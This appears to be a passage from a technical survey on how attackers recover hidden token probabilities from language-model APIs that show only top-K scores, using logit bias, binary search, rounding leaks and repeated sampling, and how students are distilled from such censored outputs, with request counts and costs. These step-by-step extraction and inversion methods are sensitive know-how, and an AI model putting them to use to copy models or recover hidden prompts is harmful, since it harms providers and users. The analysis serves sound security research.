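| Gemma-3-12B | 3,840 | 3,841 | 192 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 205 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 4,097 | 205 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 5,121 | 256 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8,192 | 8,192 | 410 |

Recovery was exact from K = d + 1 on all seven models, apart from rounding error. The two Llama models met the cutoff for recovery one score early, at K = d, because their errors there were only about $10^{-7}$ and $3 \times 10^{-8}$ nats. This is consistent with the theory, which rules out only exact recovery below d + 1. Khanbayov and Kurban did not test the Gemma models below K = d + 1.

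For these models, recovering the full distribution requires the probabilities of between 1% and 6.4% of the tokens in the vocabulary. That is 100 to 400 times as many tokens as OpenAI shows in a response.

The threshold assumes exact scores. When some rows of W are nearly dependent, small errors in the scores can become large errors in h. In the five-token example, the score for "roof" is the score for "mat" minus twice the first number in h, so an error of 0.1 in the score for "bed" becomes an error of 0.2 for "roof". Khanbayov and Kurban also rebuilt distributions from hidden vectors stored with eight bits per number. The error was $2.0 \times 10^{-4}$ nats on a real model and $2.6 \times 10^{-11}$ nats on a synthetic one. Tests on random matrices can therefore make recovery from rounded scores look much easier than it is.

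Attackers can reduce this problem by using more than the minimum number of scores. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to reconstruct hidden prompts from next-token probabilities. The model did better with the probabilities of d + 100 randomly chosen tokens than with those of the first d tokens in the vocabulary, probably because some of the first d have nearly dependent rows.

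Using one position per prompt, their model reconstructed 27.0% of prompts to Llama 2 exactly, compared with 26.6% for an earlier method that used the whole distribution. For the chat version, the figures were 24.3% and 17.0%. These results also support the theory, since the smaller set of numbers evidently kept all the useful information. The method doesn't need W, because the d numbers it computes are a fixed linear transformation of h, and the reconstruction model can learn to use them in that form.

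The calculation changes if a model passes its logits through a soft cap, a smooth function that keeps them within a fixed range. Khanbayov and Kurban note that the function is known and reversible, so the attacker can undo it before solving for h. If the API also hides the additive constant, the attacker has to search for it. A model that mixes several softmax distributions, each computed from its own hidden vector, doesn't have the simple d-dimensional structure, and its threshold is higher.

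### When K is below the threshold

With K = 20, the attacker has 19 equations, which for Llama-3.1-8B leave 4,077 of the 4,096 dimensions of h undetermined. The attacker also knows that every hidden token scores at most τ, which gives one inequality per hidden token. Together, the equations and inequalities describe all the vectors h that fit the response.

Suppose the API in the five-token example shows only "mat" and "sofa". The difference between their logits still fixes the second number in h at 1, but leaves the first, $h_1$, unknown. The logit for "sofa" is $h_1$ and the logit for "bed" is 1. Since "bed" can't rank above "sofa", $h_1$ must be at least 1. "Roof" and "car" give weaker limits on $h_1$. The hidden tokens have a total probability of 0.276 at $h_1 = 1$, and this total falls towards 0 as $h_1$ grows, so the TV diameter is 0.276. It is 0.447 for an attacker who doesn't know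 W, because that attacker has to allow for all three hidden tokens tying with "sofa", which no value of h can produce.

Normalised log-probabilities would settle this example, because they give a hidden tail mass of 0.102, which only $h_1 = 2$ produces. More generally, if K = d, the scores leave a line of possible vectors, and except in degenerate cases, at most two points on that line match the known tail mass. Khanbayov and Kurban reach a similar result from the model's final normalisation step, which confines h to the surface of an ellipsoid that a line can cross at most twice. Either constraint replaces about one score, so it helps little with real models, where an API with K = 20 returns thousands too few.

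The remaining set is also hard to compute for real models. An attacker could find the highest possible score of each hidden token by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues used similar programs in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) to check whether a given W could have produced an observed ranking of tokens. For Olmo 3 8B, which has 100,352 tokens and a hidden width of 4,096, each program took two to three minutes with a commercial solver. At that speed, running one program for every hidden token would take about six months for a single position.

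Solving a separate program for each token would probably improve little on $U_K$ at K = 20. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any token can come first for some h, so most hidden tokens could reach τ individually. They can't all do so at once, so the true diameter must be below $U_K$, but separate programs don't account for this. Neither Nie and colleagues nor Khanbayov and Kurban calculate the diameter for an attacker who knows W and sees 20 scores.

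Choosing one vector that fits the equations can be worse than ignoring W. Below the threshold, Khanbayov and Kurban used the shortest vector that satisfied the equations, without the ceilings. This vector fits all the visible scores but can give hidden tokens far too much probability. For Qwen3-1.7B at K = 256, the median KL error was 0.485 nats. The hidden tokens seem very likely to have held less than 0.04 of the probability, since in the pair's other experiments on two Qwen3 models, the median probability outside the top 1,024 tokens was only 0.0004 to 0.0006. If so, an attacker with normalised log-probabilities could have guaranteed a smaller error without using W, by spreading the remaining probability evenly over the hidden tokens.

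The inequalities become more informative as K grows, even below d. In tests by Finlayson and colleagues, the top 2,481 tokens of one Olmo 3 8B ranking were enough to rule out the last layer of the model's instruction-tuned version. For the much smaller Pythia 70M, fewer than 100 tokens were enough to rule out a random matrix. The inequalities can therefore be restrictive well before K reaches d + 1, though these experiments tested which model produced an output, not how precisely an attacker could recover h.

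### Patterns across prompts

The last layer connects the tokens at one position. Positions are also connected to each other, but the averaging result of the previous section assumes they are not.

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, arranged logits in a large table. Each row corresponds to the beginning of a text, and each column to a possible continuation paired with a token that might come next. The entry is that token's logit after the beginning and continuation, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. If the table has rank r, every row is a weighted sum of the same r rows. The low rank of the last layer constrains the logits at only one position at a time, so it does not by itself imply that the table has low rank.

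The tables were close to low rank for a wide range of open models. The usual measure is how fast the singular values fall, because each value measures how much one more basic row contributes. In OLMo-7b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the i-th singular value fell roughly as $i^{-0.536}$. When the exponent is above 0.5, a fixed rank achieves a given average error however large the table becomes, but when it is below 0.5, the required rank grows with the table. The measured exponent is only slightly above 0.5, but it hardly changed as the table grew. An untrained model had an exponent of 0.374, so the structure comes from training.

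When Golowich and colleagues replaced the continuations with random sequences of tokens, largely the same weighted sums still related the rows. They then expressed a target prompt as a weighted sum of other prompts and used the model's outputs on those prompts to continue the target. Over 15 tokens, the results were closer to the model's real distribution than an earlier training checkpoint's were. This worked even when the other prompts were nonsense.

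An attacker could in principle use this to fill in hidden logits at one prompt from complete outputs at others. But to find the weights, Golowich and colleagues needed the model's logits for the target prompt followed by various other continuations. They suggest that the weights might instead be found using a different model, since the relationships partly carry over between models, but they leave this for future work.

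*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) proves that an algorithm can copy any model with approximately low rank in this sense in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows only as a power of the rank, vocabulary size and text length. The copy is close to the original in TV distance over whole texts, which is a much stronger result than recovering the distribution at one position.

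The theorem makes two demanding assumptions. The first is that the attacker can submit any sequence and receive the log-probability of every token in the vocabulary. The paper describes this as reflecting common APIs, but an API with top-K censoring returns far less, and an attacker would first have to recover each full list by other means. The second is that the approximation error falls with rank $r$ as $1/r^C$ for some large constant $C$. The measured error for OLMo2-1b fell as about $1/r^{0.1}$, and at that rate, halving the error takes a rank about a thousand times as large. The theorem therefore shows that the structure is enough for efficient copying in principle, but not that anyone can copy current models this way.

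The same paper explains why the algorithm needs probabilities and not just text. Even models of rank 2 can encode noisy parity, the problem of finding a hidden rule from examples when some of the answers are wrong. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient algorithm can solve it from random examples alone. This is a worst-case result, so ordinary language models may be much easier to learn from text.

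### Rankings without scores

An API could return tokens in order of probability without any numbers. A single ranking gives little information about the size of the probabilities, because doubling every logit leaves the order unchanged but makes the distribution much more concentrated. However, one can approximately recover the last layer from many rankings.

Finlayson and colleagues showed in their 2026 paper on rankings how to recover the subspace that contains a model's logits. Their method measures how the ranks of each pair of tokens correlate across prompts. If the hidden vectors follow a multivariate normal distribution, these rank correlations determine the correlations between the logits. If every token's logit also has the same variance across prompts, the logit correlations determine the subspace. The theorem guarantees recovery only as the number of rankings goes to infinity.

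The second assumption held well for most tokens in Pythia 70M, but the first was only a rough approximation. The attacker puts the rankings in a table and computes its singular values. The singular values drop sharply after the d-th, which reveals the hidden width d, and the first d directions approximate the subspace. The approximation improved with more rankings but remained coarse, and almost none of the real model's rankings were possible under the recovered matrix. An attacker who used that matrix in the equations above would get unreliable values for the hidden logits.

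Showing only the K highest-ranked tokens prevents the attack when K is small. For Pythia 70M, whose vocabulary has 50,304 tokens, the recovered matrix was a worse match for the model's last layer than the last layer of a similar model with different training data until K reached about 16,000. For Olmo 3 8B, it was still a worse match than a related model's last layer at K = 4,096. An API that shows 20 tokens is far below either figure. However, if users can ban tokens of their choice, they can still recover the full ranking by repeatedly banning the top token and asking again.

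## Recovering hidden probabilities with repeated queries

The bounds so far are based on a single response, and repeating the prompt under the same settings doesn't tighten them. But a request with different settings can return the scores of different tokens. The identified set then shrinks to the distributions that fit both responses, and after enough such requests only one distribution is left.

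Users can learn more from a setting that targets individual tokens than from one that affects all tokens alike, such as temperature. If an API returns log-probabilities computed at the user's chosen temperature, each new temperature adds one constraint on the hidden logits as a group. Enough temperatures would in principle reveal the full list of hidden probabilities, but not which token has which. Logit bias targets individual tokens, so it reveals both the probabilities and the tokens they belong to.

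The main results on logit bias date from 2023 and 2024, when commercial APIs added the bias before computing log-probabilities. After Carlini and colleagues disclosed their attack, OpenAI stopped the bias from affecting the top log-probabilities, and many newer models return no log-probabilities. The fastest methods therefore no longer work on OpenAI's API, but they still work on any API that returns log-probabilities computed after the bias is added. Slower methods need only the ability to set a bias, so they work even when an API returns no log-probabilities.

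### Comparing each token with a reference token

Let R be the most likely token and i a hidden one. The user adds a bias B to the logit of i, large enough to lift it into the top K, and reads the log-probabilities $y_i$ and $y_R$. If D is the logarithm of softmax's denominator in this request, then $y_i = z_i + B - D$ and $y_R = z_R - D$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

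D depends on every hidden token, but it cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another in the same response. In the example with "mat", "sofa" and "roof", suppose the API shows two tokens and the user adds a bias of 5 to the logit of "roof". The API returns −0.066 for "roof" and −3.066 for "mat". The difference is 3, and subtracting the bias gives −2, so the original logit of "roof" is 2 below that of "mat". Without the bias, the API returns −0.408 for "mat", so the log-probability of "roof" is −2.408 and its probability is 0.090.

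The reference token always occupies one of the top K places, so each request reveals K − 1 other logits. For V = 100,000 and K = 5, Finlayson and colleagues estimate 25,000 requests per distribution. With K = 20, the response in the worked example would take about 5,260 requests.

An attacker who accepts a small error needs far fewer requests, because negative biases reveal the most likely hidden tokens first. The attacker keeps the top token as the reference and gives the other 19 visible tokens a bias of −100. The next response then shows the reference and the tokens at ranks 21 to 39. OpenAI's API allowed biases on up to 300 tokens in 2024, so 16 requests would have reached about rank 305. With the realistic tail from the earlier sections, reaching that rank lowers the hidden tail mass from 0.05 to about 0.014 and the minimax KL risk from 0.345 to about 0.07 nats.

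Carlini and colleagues also found a way to cover several positions with one request. They give one token a large bias and four others a slightly smaller one, so the model writes the first token repeatedly while the other four stay in the top five. Each repetition makes the text one token longer, which creates a new position and reveals four more logits. The text is meaningless, but that doesn't matter to an attacker who is collecting distributions to extract the last layer.

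Even a very restricted bias leaks information. Suppose the API shows only the top token's log-probability and the user can do no more than lower one token's logit by 1. Lowering "roof" raises the probability of "mat" from 0.665 to 0.705. If $y$ and $y'$ are the log-probabilities of "mat" before and after, the probability of "roof" is

$$p = \frac{\exp(y - y') - 1}{1/e - 1}$$

This takes one request per token but requires very precise log-probabilities. A token with a probability of one in a million changes the top log-probability by only 0.0000006, so an API that rounds to a few decimal places would hide it.

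### Numerical instability and varying responses

Carlini et al. and Finlayson et al. both tried to recover one more logit per request by omitting the reference token. The user adds a bias to K hidden tokens so that they appear in the output, sums their probabilities, and infers the scale from the small remainder. This works in exact arithmetic. But if the K tokens originally had a combined probability of 0.0001 and the bias is 30, the remainder is about 0.000000001. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, so the remainder is lost to rounding.

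In theory, the method needs 0.2 requests per logit when K = 5. In practice, Carlini and colleagues needed 0.64 because they had to repeat requests with other biases, and their results were less precise than with the reference token. A smaller bias leaves more probability for the other tokens but may not bring the biased tokens into the top K. Carlini and colleagues mention two later methods for managing this trade-off. One starts with a low bias and raises it only for tokens that have not yet appeared, and the other sets each token's bias from an existing estimate of its logit.

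An API may also give different answers to identical requests. Finlayson and colleagues saw this with OpenAI's API in 2024 and suspected that several copies of the model were running on different hardware. They propose leaving the two most likely tokens unbiased. Biasing other tokens doesn't change the gap between these two log-probabilities, but the gap differs slightly from copy to copy, so the user can sort the responses by copy and reconstruct one copy's distribution from its own responses. With four copies and K = 5, each request reveals three logits and a quarter of the requests reach any given copy, so the estimated number of calls rises to 133,000.

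Sorting works only if there are few versions. Price and colleagues found that the scores from open models can depend on which other requests the server processes at the same time. In that case, there may be too many versions to separate, and the attacker would have to average the scores from repeated requests instead.

### Binary search with only the chosen token

*Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) described how to recover a distribution without log-probabilities, using an API that returns only the top token but accepts a logit bias. At temperature zero, the API returns token i when the bias added to it exceeds the gap between its logit and the top logit. The user finds that gap by binary search.

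Suppose the gap between a token's score and the top token's is 12.3, which makes the token about 220,000 times less likely, and the user knows only that the gap is between 0 and 100. Biases of 50, 25 and 12.5 each make it the top token, but 6.25, 9.38, 10.94, 11.72 and 12.11 are too small. After these eight requests, the user knows the gap is between 12.11 and 12.5, and each further request halves the range. Once the user has the gaps for all tokens, softmax turns them into probabilities, including the total hidden probability that unnormalised scores leave unknown.

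The number of requests is the vocabulary size times the number of halvings. Narrowing a range of 100 to a precision of one millionth takes about 27 requests per token, or 2.7 million for a vocabulary of 100,000. Finlayson and colleagues give 800,000 for the same case, but that figure matches a base-10 logarithm, and halving requires base 2.

Biasing many tokens at once is much faster. If the API returns token k, the biased logit of k is at least as high as that of every other token, so one answer gives hundreds of inequalities. Carlini and colleagues keep a lower and an upper limit for each logit and tighten them after every answer. Their best version chooses the biases so that every biased token is roughly equally likely to be returned, which makes each answer as informative as possible.

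They measured precision as the average number of bits on which the recovered and true logits agreed. The last column shows their cost per logit multiplied by 100,000.

| What the API returns | Method | Bits of precision | Requests per logit | Requests for V = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5 log-probabilities | Reference token | 23.0 | 0.25 | 25,000 |
| Top-5 log-probabilities | No reference token | 11.5 | 0.64 | 64,000 |
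| Top-1 log-probability | Lowering one logit by 1 | 6.1 | 1.0 | 100,000 |
| Chosen token only | Binary search | 7.2 | 10.0 | 1,000,000 |
| Chosen token only | Many tokens, middle of each range | 15.7 | 5.4 | 540,000 |
| Chosen token only | Many tokens, equal chances | 18.0 | 3.7 | 370,000 |

Removing the log-probabilities therefore raised the number of requests needed per logit about fifteenfold, from 0.25 to 3.7, but the attacker could still recover logits to within a few millionths. Few uses need such precision. Even 7.2 bits of precision corresponds to an error of about 0.007 in a logit, or less than 1% in a probability ratio.

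Under the assumptions of Carlini and colleagues, the best method can't be improved much. If the user can bias 300 tokens, each answer is one of about 300 possibilities and carries at most 8.2 bits of information. Recovering a logit to 18 bits of precision, when it could be anywhere in a range of width 100, then takes at least 3.0 requests. Real logits are not spread evenly over that range, so an attacker who uses their typical distribution might need fewer requests.

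All these methods assume that every request reaches the same position with the same logits. A reasoning model that writes different hidden text before each answer breaks this assumption.

### Savings from a known subspace

An attacker who knows the subspace that contains all of a model's logits needs to measure only about d of them to calculate the rest. For a model with d = 4,096 and an API with K = 5, Finlayson and colleagues estimate about 800 calls per distribution instead of 25,000. This assumes five logits per call, and the more stable reference-token method would need about 1,000 calls. If the API returns only the chosen token, the best method in the table would need about 15,000 requests, and small errors can still grow in the solution, as the previous section warned.

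The attacker must first learn the subspace, which takes about 4,096 complete distributions, or 100 million calls. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that this would cost 512 US dollars for a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, while Carlini and colleagues estimated 2,000 and 8,000 dollars for extracting the last layer of two versions of that model. At 2024 prices, the number of requests was evidently a bigger obstacle than the money. The subspace saves calls only for an attacker who wants more than about 4,096 distributions, unless another attacker has already published it.

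### What rounding reveals

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so in exact arithmetic neither log-probabilities nor binary search can reveal the constant. But computers round their results, and Chen and Gong (2026) showed in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that this rounding reveals the constant.

A 32-bit floating-point number can take only certain values, and the spacing between them doubles at every power of two. Neighbouring values are about 0.0000019 apart just below 32 and about 0.0000038 apart just above it. Chen and Gong give an example with two pairs of logits. Both logits are 0.125 higher in one pair than in the other, so the two pairs give identical probabilities. The user adds 2 to the first token's logit and about 4.0000014 to the second token's.

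| | Logits 30 and 28 | Logits 29.875 and 27.875 |
|---|---|---|
| First token with bias | 32 | 31.875 |
| Second token with bias, exact | 32.0000014 | 31.8750014 |
| Second token with bias, rounded | 32 | 31.8750019 |
| Token returned, if ties go to the first | First | Second |

The answer depends on whether the sum crosses 32, and therefore on the actual size of the logits. With a series of such tests, Chen and Gong recover the exact logits of two tokens in at most 52 requests, if the attacker knows roughly where the logits lie and the server's arithmetic is stable. On three widely used serving programs, their full procedure succeeded for all 128 test prompts to Qwen3-0.6B, averaging about 119 requests per prompt. They ran the servers themselves, so it is unknown whether any commercial API leaks logits this way. In tests on two small Pythia models, changing the number of requests the server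 handled together altered the last digits of the recovered logits for 15 of 16 inputs.

The constant matters to someone who wants the model's weights, because adding the same vector v to every row of the last layer W changes all the logits by the same amount, $v \cdot h$, where h is the hidden vector. This change cancels out in the differences between logits, but v can be recovered from the constants for many prompts. Chen and Gong used these constants to extract the complete last layer of a toy model with 512 tokens and a hidden width of 64, up to an unavoidable change of coordinates in h. The relative error was at most four millionths.

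None of this improves the recovered distribution, because the differences between logits already determine every probability exactly.

### Estimating probabilities from text alone

Without log-probabilities or logit bias, an attacker can only send the same prompt many times and count how often each first token appears. If a token has probability $p$, the standard error of its observed share after $n$ draws is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a rare token, the relative standard error is close to $1/\sqrt{np}$, where $np$ is the expected number of times the token appears.

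The twentieth token in the worked response has a probability of 0.0005, so it appears on average once in 2,000 draws. There is a 37% chance that 2,000 draws don't include it. Estimating its probability with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 appearances, or about 200,000 draws. If a token never appears in n draws, the attacker can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 3/n.

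Logit bias greatly reduces the number of draws needed to estimate a small probability, even when the API samples at random. With a bias of 13.8, a token with a probability of one in a million comes up about half the time. The attacker can then estimate its biased odds to within about 20% from 100 draws, and subtract the bias from the log-odds to recover the original odds. Counting draws without the bias would take 25 million draws for the same accuracy.

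Very rough probability estimates can be useful if there are many of them. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether one model derives from another, using the fact that models assign slightly higher probability to text that appeared late in their training. The researchers took 3 million passages from the training data of OLMo-7B, gave the model the first 16 tokens of each and sampled the next token. They estimated the real next token's probability as the share of samples that matched it.

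| Samples per passage | Rank correlation with the true log-probabilities |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 0.92 |

With one sample, each estimate is either 0 or 1, yet the test still detected the model's origin (p = 0.00016). The correlations compare one chosen token per passage across millions of passages, so they don't show that 16 samples recover 92% of a distribution or even rank the tokens at one position. At any single position, 16 samples can't distinguish a token with probability 0.001 from one with probability zero.

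### Unseen tokens and the Good–Turing estimate

The missing mass is the total probability of all tokens that have not yet appeared. It corresponds to the hidden tail mass of a top-K response, except that the set of visible tokens is random. Simple counting estimates the missing mass as zero, which makes KL(p‖q) infinite.

The Good–Turing estimate, which is the number of tokens seen exactly once divided by the number of draws, is better. *Next-token functional estimation* (Nakul, Muthukumar and Pananjady, 2026) explains it as a leave-one-out method, which removes each draw in turn and checks whether its token appears among the others. The token is missing only if it occurred exactly once, so the share of draws whose token is missing estimates the chance that the next draw will be a new token.

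In the worked response with the realistic tail, 2,000 draws would include about 72 tokens seen exactly once, so the estimate would be 72/2,000, or 0.036. This agrees with the average missing mass, which one can calculate from the true probabilities:

| Draws | Average missing mass |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.036 |
| 200,000 | 0.007 |
| 20 million | 0.0009 |

Drawing a hundred times as many samples reduces the missing mass (the total probability of unseen tokens) only five- to eightfold, because so many tokens share the tail. Estimating the missing mass also doesn't show which unseen tokens have that probability, so the attacker is in much the same position as with normalised log-probabilities.

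The Good–Turing estimate requires independent draws. When Nakul and colleagues applied it to a simulated process that tends to repeat its last value, the error didn't shrink as the sample grew. An attacker therefore can't use the tokens of one long answer as the sample. Each draw has to start from the same prompt, and a service that stores and repeats earlier answers would spoil the estimate.

### How many draws a small KL error requires

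A simple way to avoid zeros is to add 1 to every token's count before dividing. Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, prove a bound on the error of this add-one estimate. After n independent draws, its expected KL error is at most

$$\log\frac{n+V}{n+1}$$

nats, whatever the true distribution. This is an upper bound, so it shows how many draws are enough but not how many are necessary.

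The following lower bound is an original calculation. Suppose a total probability t is split equally among m tokens, chosen at random from the vocabulary, and one token known to the attacker has the rest. After n draws, the tokens among the m that have not yet appeared still hold, on average, a probability of $t(1-t/m)^n$. Nothing distinguishes them from the other unseen tokens, so the best reconstruction treats all unseen tokens alike and makes the likely ones too improbable by a factor of at least about V/m. The expected KL error is therefore at least

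$$t\left(1-\frac{t}{m}\right)^n \log\frac{V}{m}$$

For a target error of δ nats, with δ no more than about 0.37, choose m = V/e and t = eδ. The expression then stays above δ until n reaches about

$$n \approx \frac{V}{e^2\,\delta}$$

No method can guarantee an average error of δ with fewer draws than this. The table gives both bounds for V = 100,000.

| Target KL error, nats | Draws that any method needs, at least | Draws that are enough with the add-one estimate |
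|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 135,000 | 950,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.35 million | 10 million |

For comparison, the best binary search recovers the whole distribution almost exactly with 370,000 requests. Text alone is therefore a poor way to get a guarantee over the whole vocabulary.

The add-one estimate is a poor choice for an attacker who expects an ordinary distribution. After 2,000 draws from the worked response, it would assign about 98% of the probability to tokens that never appeared, when their actual share is about 4%. Scaling down the observed shares so that unseen tokens get the Good–Turing total would be far more accurate here, though it lacks the add-one estimate's guarantee.

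### Filtered sampling

Filters that remove unlikely tokens before sampling also limit what counting can recover. A top-p filter keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches p. In the worked response, a filter with p = 0.95 keeps exactly the 20 visible tokens. The observed share of the top token approaches 0.40 instead of its true probability of 0.38, and the removed tokens never appear, however many samples the attacker draws. The Good–Turing estimate therefore falls to zero, even though the model assigns them a total probability of 0.05.

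The attacker's remaining uncertainty depends on what they know about the filter. If they know it is a top-p filter with p = 0.95, the removed tokens have a total probability of at most 0.05. If they know only that the service keeps the top 20 tokens, the TV diameter is 0.981, the same as for unnormalised scores. The removed tokens can reappear only if a setting changes which tokens pass the filter, such as a logit bias that the service adds before filtering.

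## Training a student on censored outputs

The queries in the previous section recover probabilities only for the prompts the attacker sends. An attacker who wants a working copy instead trains a student model on the teacher's outputs. The student assigns a probability to every token after any text, so it also estimates probabilities for tokens the API hid and for prompts the attacker never sent. The accuracy of these estimates depends partly on how the training loss treats the hidden tokens.

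### Losses for incomplete outputs

If the attacker sees full distributions, the usual loss is KL(p‖q), where p is the teacher's distribution and q the student's. Its gradient with respect to the student's logit for token i is $q_i - p_i$. Training therefore lowers a token's logit when the student's probability for it is above the teacher's, raises it when the probability is below, and stops when the two distributions agree.

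With top-K scores, most of the $p_i$ are missing. Suppose the vocabulary has 12 tokens and the API returns the top four, with probabilities 0.40, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08. Suppose also that the eight hidden tokens have probability 0.025 each, or 0.20 in total.

The attacker can truncate only the teacher's distribution, setting the targets for hidden tokens to zero and rescaling the visible ones to 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, while the student still computes probabilities for all 12 tokens. This trains the student to give hidden tokens no probability. *Let the Data Decide* (2026) describes a current recipe of this kind. Leaving out the rescaling leads to the same result. Anshumann and colleagues show that the gradient is then $(1-t)\,q_i - p_i$ for visible tokens and $(1-t)\,q_i$ for hidden ones, where t is the hidden tail mass, so it is zero only when the student matches the rescaled probabilities.

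The attacker can also train the student to minimise either of the restricted KL measures described earlier. One renormalises both distributions over the four visible tokens. The other groups the hidden tokens into a single tail category with a total probability of 0.20, which requires normalised log-probabilities.

The next table gives each loss, in nats, for four students that all have the right proportions among the visible tokens.

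| Student | KL over all tokens | Only the teacher truncated | Both renormalised | One tail category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the teacher | 0 | 0.223 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden total of 0.60 | 0.335 | 0.916 | 0 | 0.335 |
| Hidden total of 0.02 | 0.298 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.298 |
| Hidden total of 0.20, but 0.19 on one token | 0.450 | 0.223 | 0 | 0 |

Truncating only the teacher's distribution gives a better score to the student that assigns the hidden tokens a total probability of 0.02 than to an exact copy of the teacher. Renormalising both distributions gives all four students a perfect score. The tail category shows whether a student assigns the hidden tokens the wrong total probability, but not whether it divides that total incorrectly among them.

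Anshumann and colleagues propose random sampling instead. At each position they draw 50 tokens from the teacher's full distribution, usually about 12 of them different, and use each token's share of the draws as its target probability. A single target is noisy, but the targets average out to the teacher's distribution, so the gradient is also correct on average. On one large batch, the gradient from 12 sampled tokens was 4 degrees from the gradient from the full distribution, compared with 58 degrees for the top 12 tokens and 30 degrees for the top 300.

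An API can supply these draws if it returns sampled text, but not if it returns only top-K scores. Getting 50 draws at one position takes 50 requests. Ordinary training on the teacher's own text is the version with the fewest draws, one per position.

### Why renormalising leaves the hidden total free

If the student adds the same constant to every visible logit, the proportions among the visible tokens stay the same but the hidden total changes. The renormalised loss depends only on those proportions, so its gradient in that direction is zero. In the 12-token example, lowering the four visible logits of an exact copy by log 6 raises the hidden total from 0.20 to 0.60 without changing the loss.

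Khanbayov and Kurban prove this for any list of tokens that the teacher alone determines, and work out what the loss omits. Let $t_p$ and $t_q$ be the hidden tail masses of the teacher and student. Let $\Delta_p$ be the average row of the student's last layer over the visible tokens minus the average over the hidden ones, weighted by the teacher's probabilities, and $\Delta_q$ the same difference weighted by the student's. Then

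$$\text{full gradient} = \text{renormalised gradient} + \left(t_p\Delta_p - t_q\Delta_q\right)$$

The renormalised loss omits the term in brackets. With K = 64 and a student of hidden width 2,048, the loss varies along at most 63 of the hidden vector's 2,048 dimensions.

The hidden total can change even when its gradient is zero. All positions share the same parameters, so an update that corrects the visible tokens also shifts the hidden total, and the loss does not reverse that shift. Khanbayov and Kurban trained Llama-3.2-1B on outputs of Llama-3.1-8B with K = 256, where the teacher's hidden tail mass averaged 0.022.

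| Loss | Student's hidden tail mass, full outputs | Student's hidden tail mass, top 256 |
|---|---|---|
| KL only | 0.047 | 0.078 |
| KL plus log-loss on real text | 0.047 | 0.054 |

Over 500 steps, the student with full outputs moved slightly towards the teacher, while the top-256 student moved away and was still drifting at the end. Adding ordinary training on real text reduced the difference about fourfold. Without this training, the average gap to the teacher fell from 0.279 at K = 16 to 0.0046 at K = 4,096, partly because fewer tokens are hidden at larger K.

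*Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) supports renormalising with experiments in which students trained without it always did worse, because they could lower the loss by moving probability to tokens outside the list. The incentive is strong if the loss weights tokens by the student's probabilities, as KL(q‖p) does. Each visible term, $q_i\log(q_i/p_i)$, is smallest when $q_i = p_i/e$, so a student can lower the loss by giving every visible token only 37% of its correct probability. Renormalising removes this incentive. Khanbayov and Kurban accept that finding, but they prove that renormalising doesn't restore the lost probability.

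The damage can be severe in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the training text and the teacher only scores it. Huang and Wei (2026), in *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on the renormalised probabilities of a stronger reasoning model's top 16 tokens. The total probability the student gave to tokens outside the teacher's top 16 rose to about 0.6. The student then often sampled those tokens, which led to text on which the teacher was itself unsure. Adding a single category for all the tokens outside the top 16 kept their total probability close to zero and raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 68.8% to 77.9%. With a Llama student, accuracy rose from 31.3% to 50.8%.

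With the tail category, K hardly mattered. A Qwen3-1.7B student averaged 30.4% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks at K = 2 and 30.9% at K = 32. A provider may therefore help an attacker more by revealing the total probability of the hidden tokens than by showing a few extra tokens. Huang and Wei found much smaller benefits when K was large or the student was already close to the teacher.

Truncation matters less when the training text is fixed in advance. For a Qwen3-0.6B student and a Qwen3-8B teacher, Khanbayov and Kurban found that raising K from 64 to 1,024 lowered the KL error only from 0.825 to 0.731 nats. With K kept at 64, switching to the smaller Qwen3-1.7B teacher lowered it to 0.488 nats. On two Qwen3 pairs, students trained on the top 1,024 tokens even predicted new text slightly better than students trained on full outputs. But the omitted tokens can be important even when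 their combined probability is small. Khanbayov and Kurban cite a study of tool use by Shen and colleagues, in which the top 32 tokens had 99.99% of the probability but included the token that decided the correct action in only 0.4% of the audited prompts.

### When a small K is worse than no teacher

Anshumann and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter students on web text, using the top K probabilities from a 3-billion-parameter teacher. They truncated only the teacher's probabilities. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between a student's confidence and its accuracy.

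| Teacher output | Log-loss on text, nats | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.81 | 1.2% |
| Top 5 | 2.96 | 7.7% |
| Top 12 | 2.87 | 4.7% |
| Top 25 | 2.82 | 3.2% |
| Top 50 | 2.80 | 2.2% |
| Top 100 | 2.77 | 1.1% |
| Top 300 | 2.76 | 1.5% |
| Full distribution | 2.75 | 0.7% |

Students trained on the teacher's top 25 or fewer tokens predicted text worse than a student trained without a teacher. The student without a teacher learns from the actual next word in the text, while the top-K loss ignores that word whenever it is outside the teacher's list. The top-K students also became overconfident, as expected from the 12-token example.

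OpenAI's maximum of 20 is in the harmful range, but an attacker can avoid this by changing the loss. When Anshumann and colleagues assigned the teacher's missing probability to the real next word, the log-loss at K = 20 fell from 2.83 to 2.76, almost as good as full distillation. With this change, even K = 5 beat the baseline. The fix requires normalised log-probabilities and real text to train on, and the text is easy to get.

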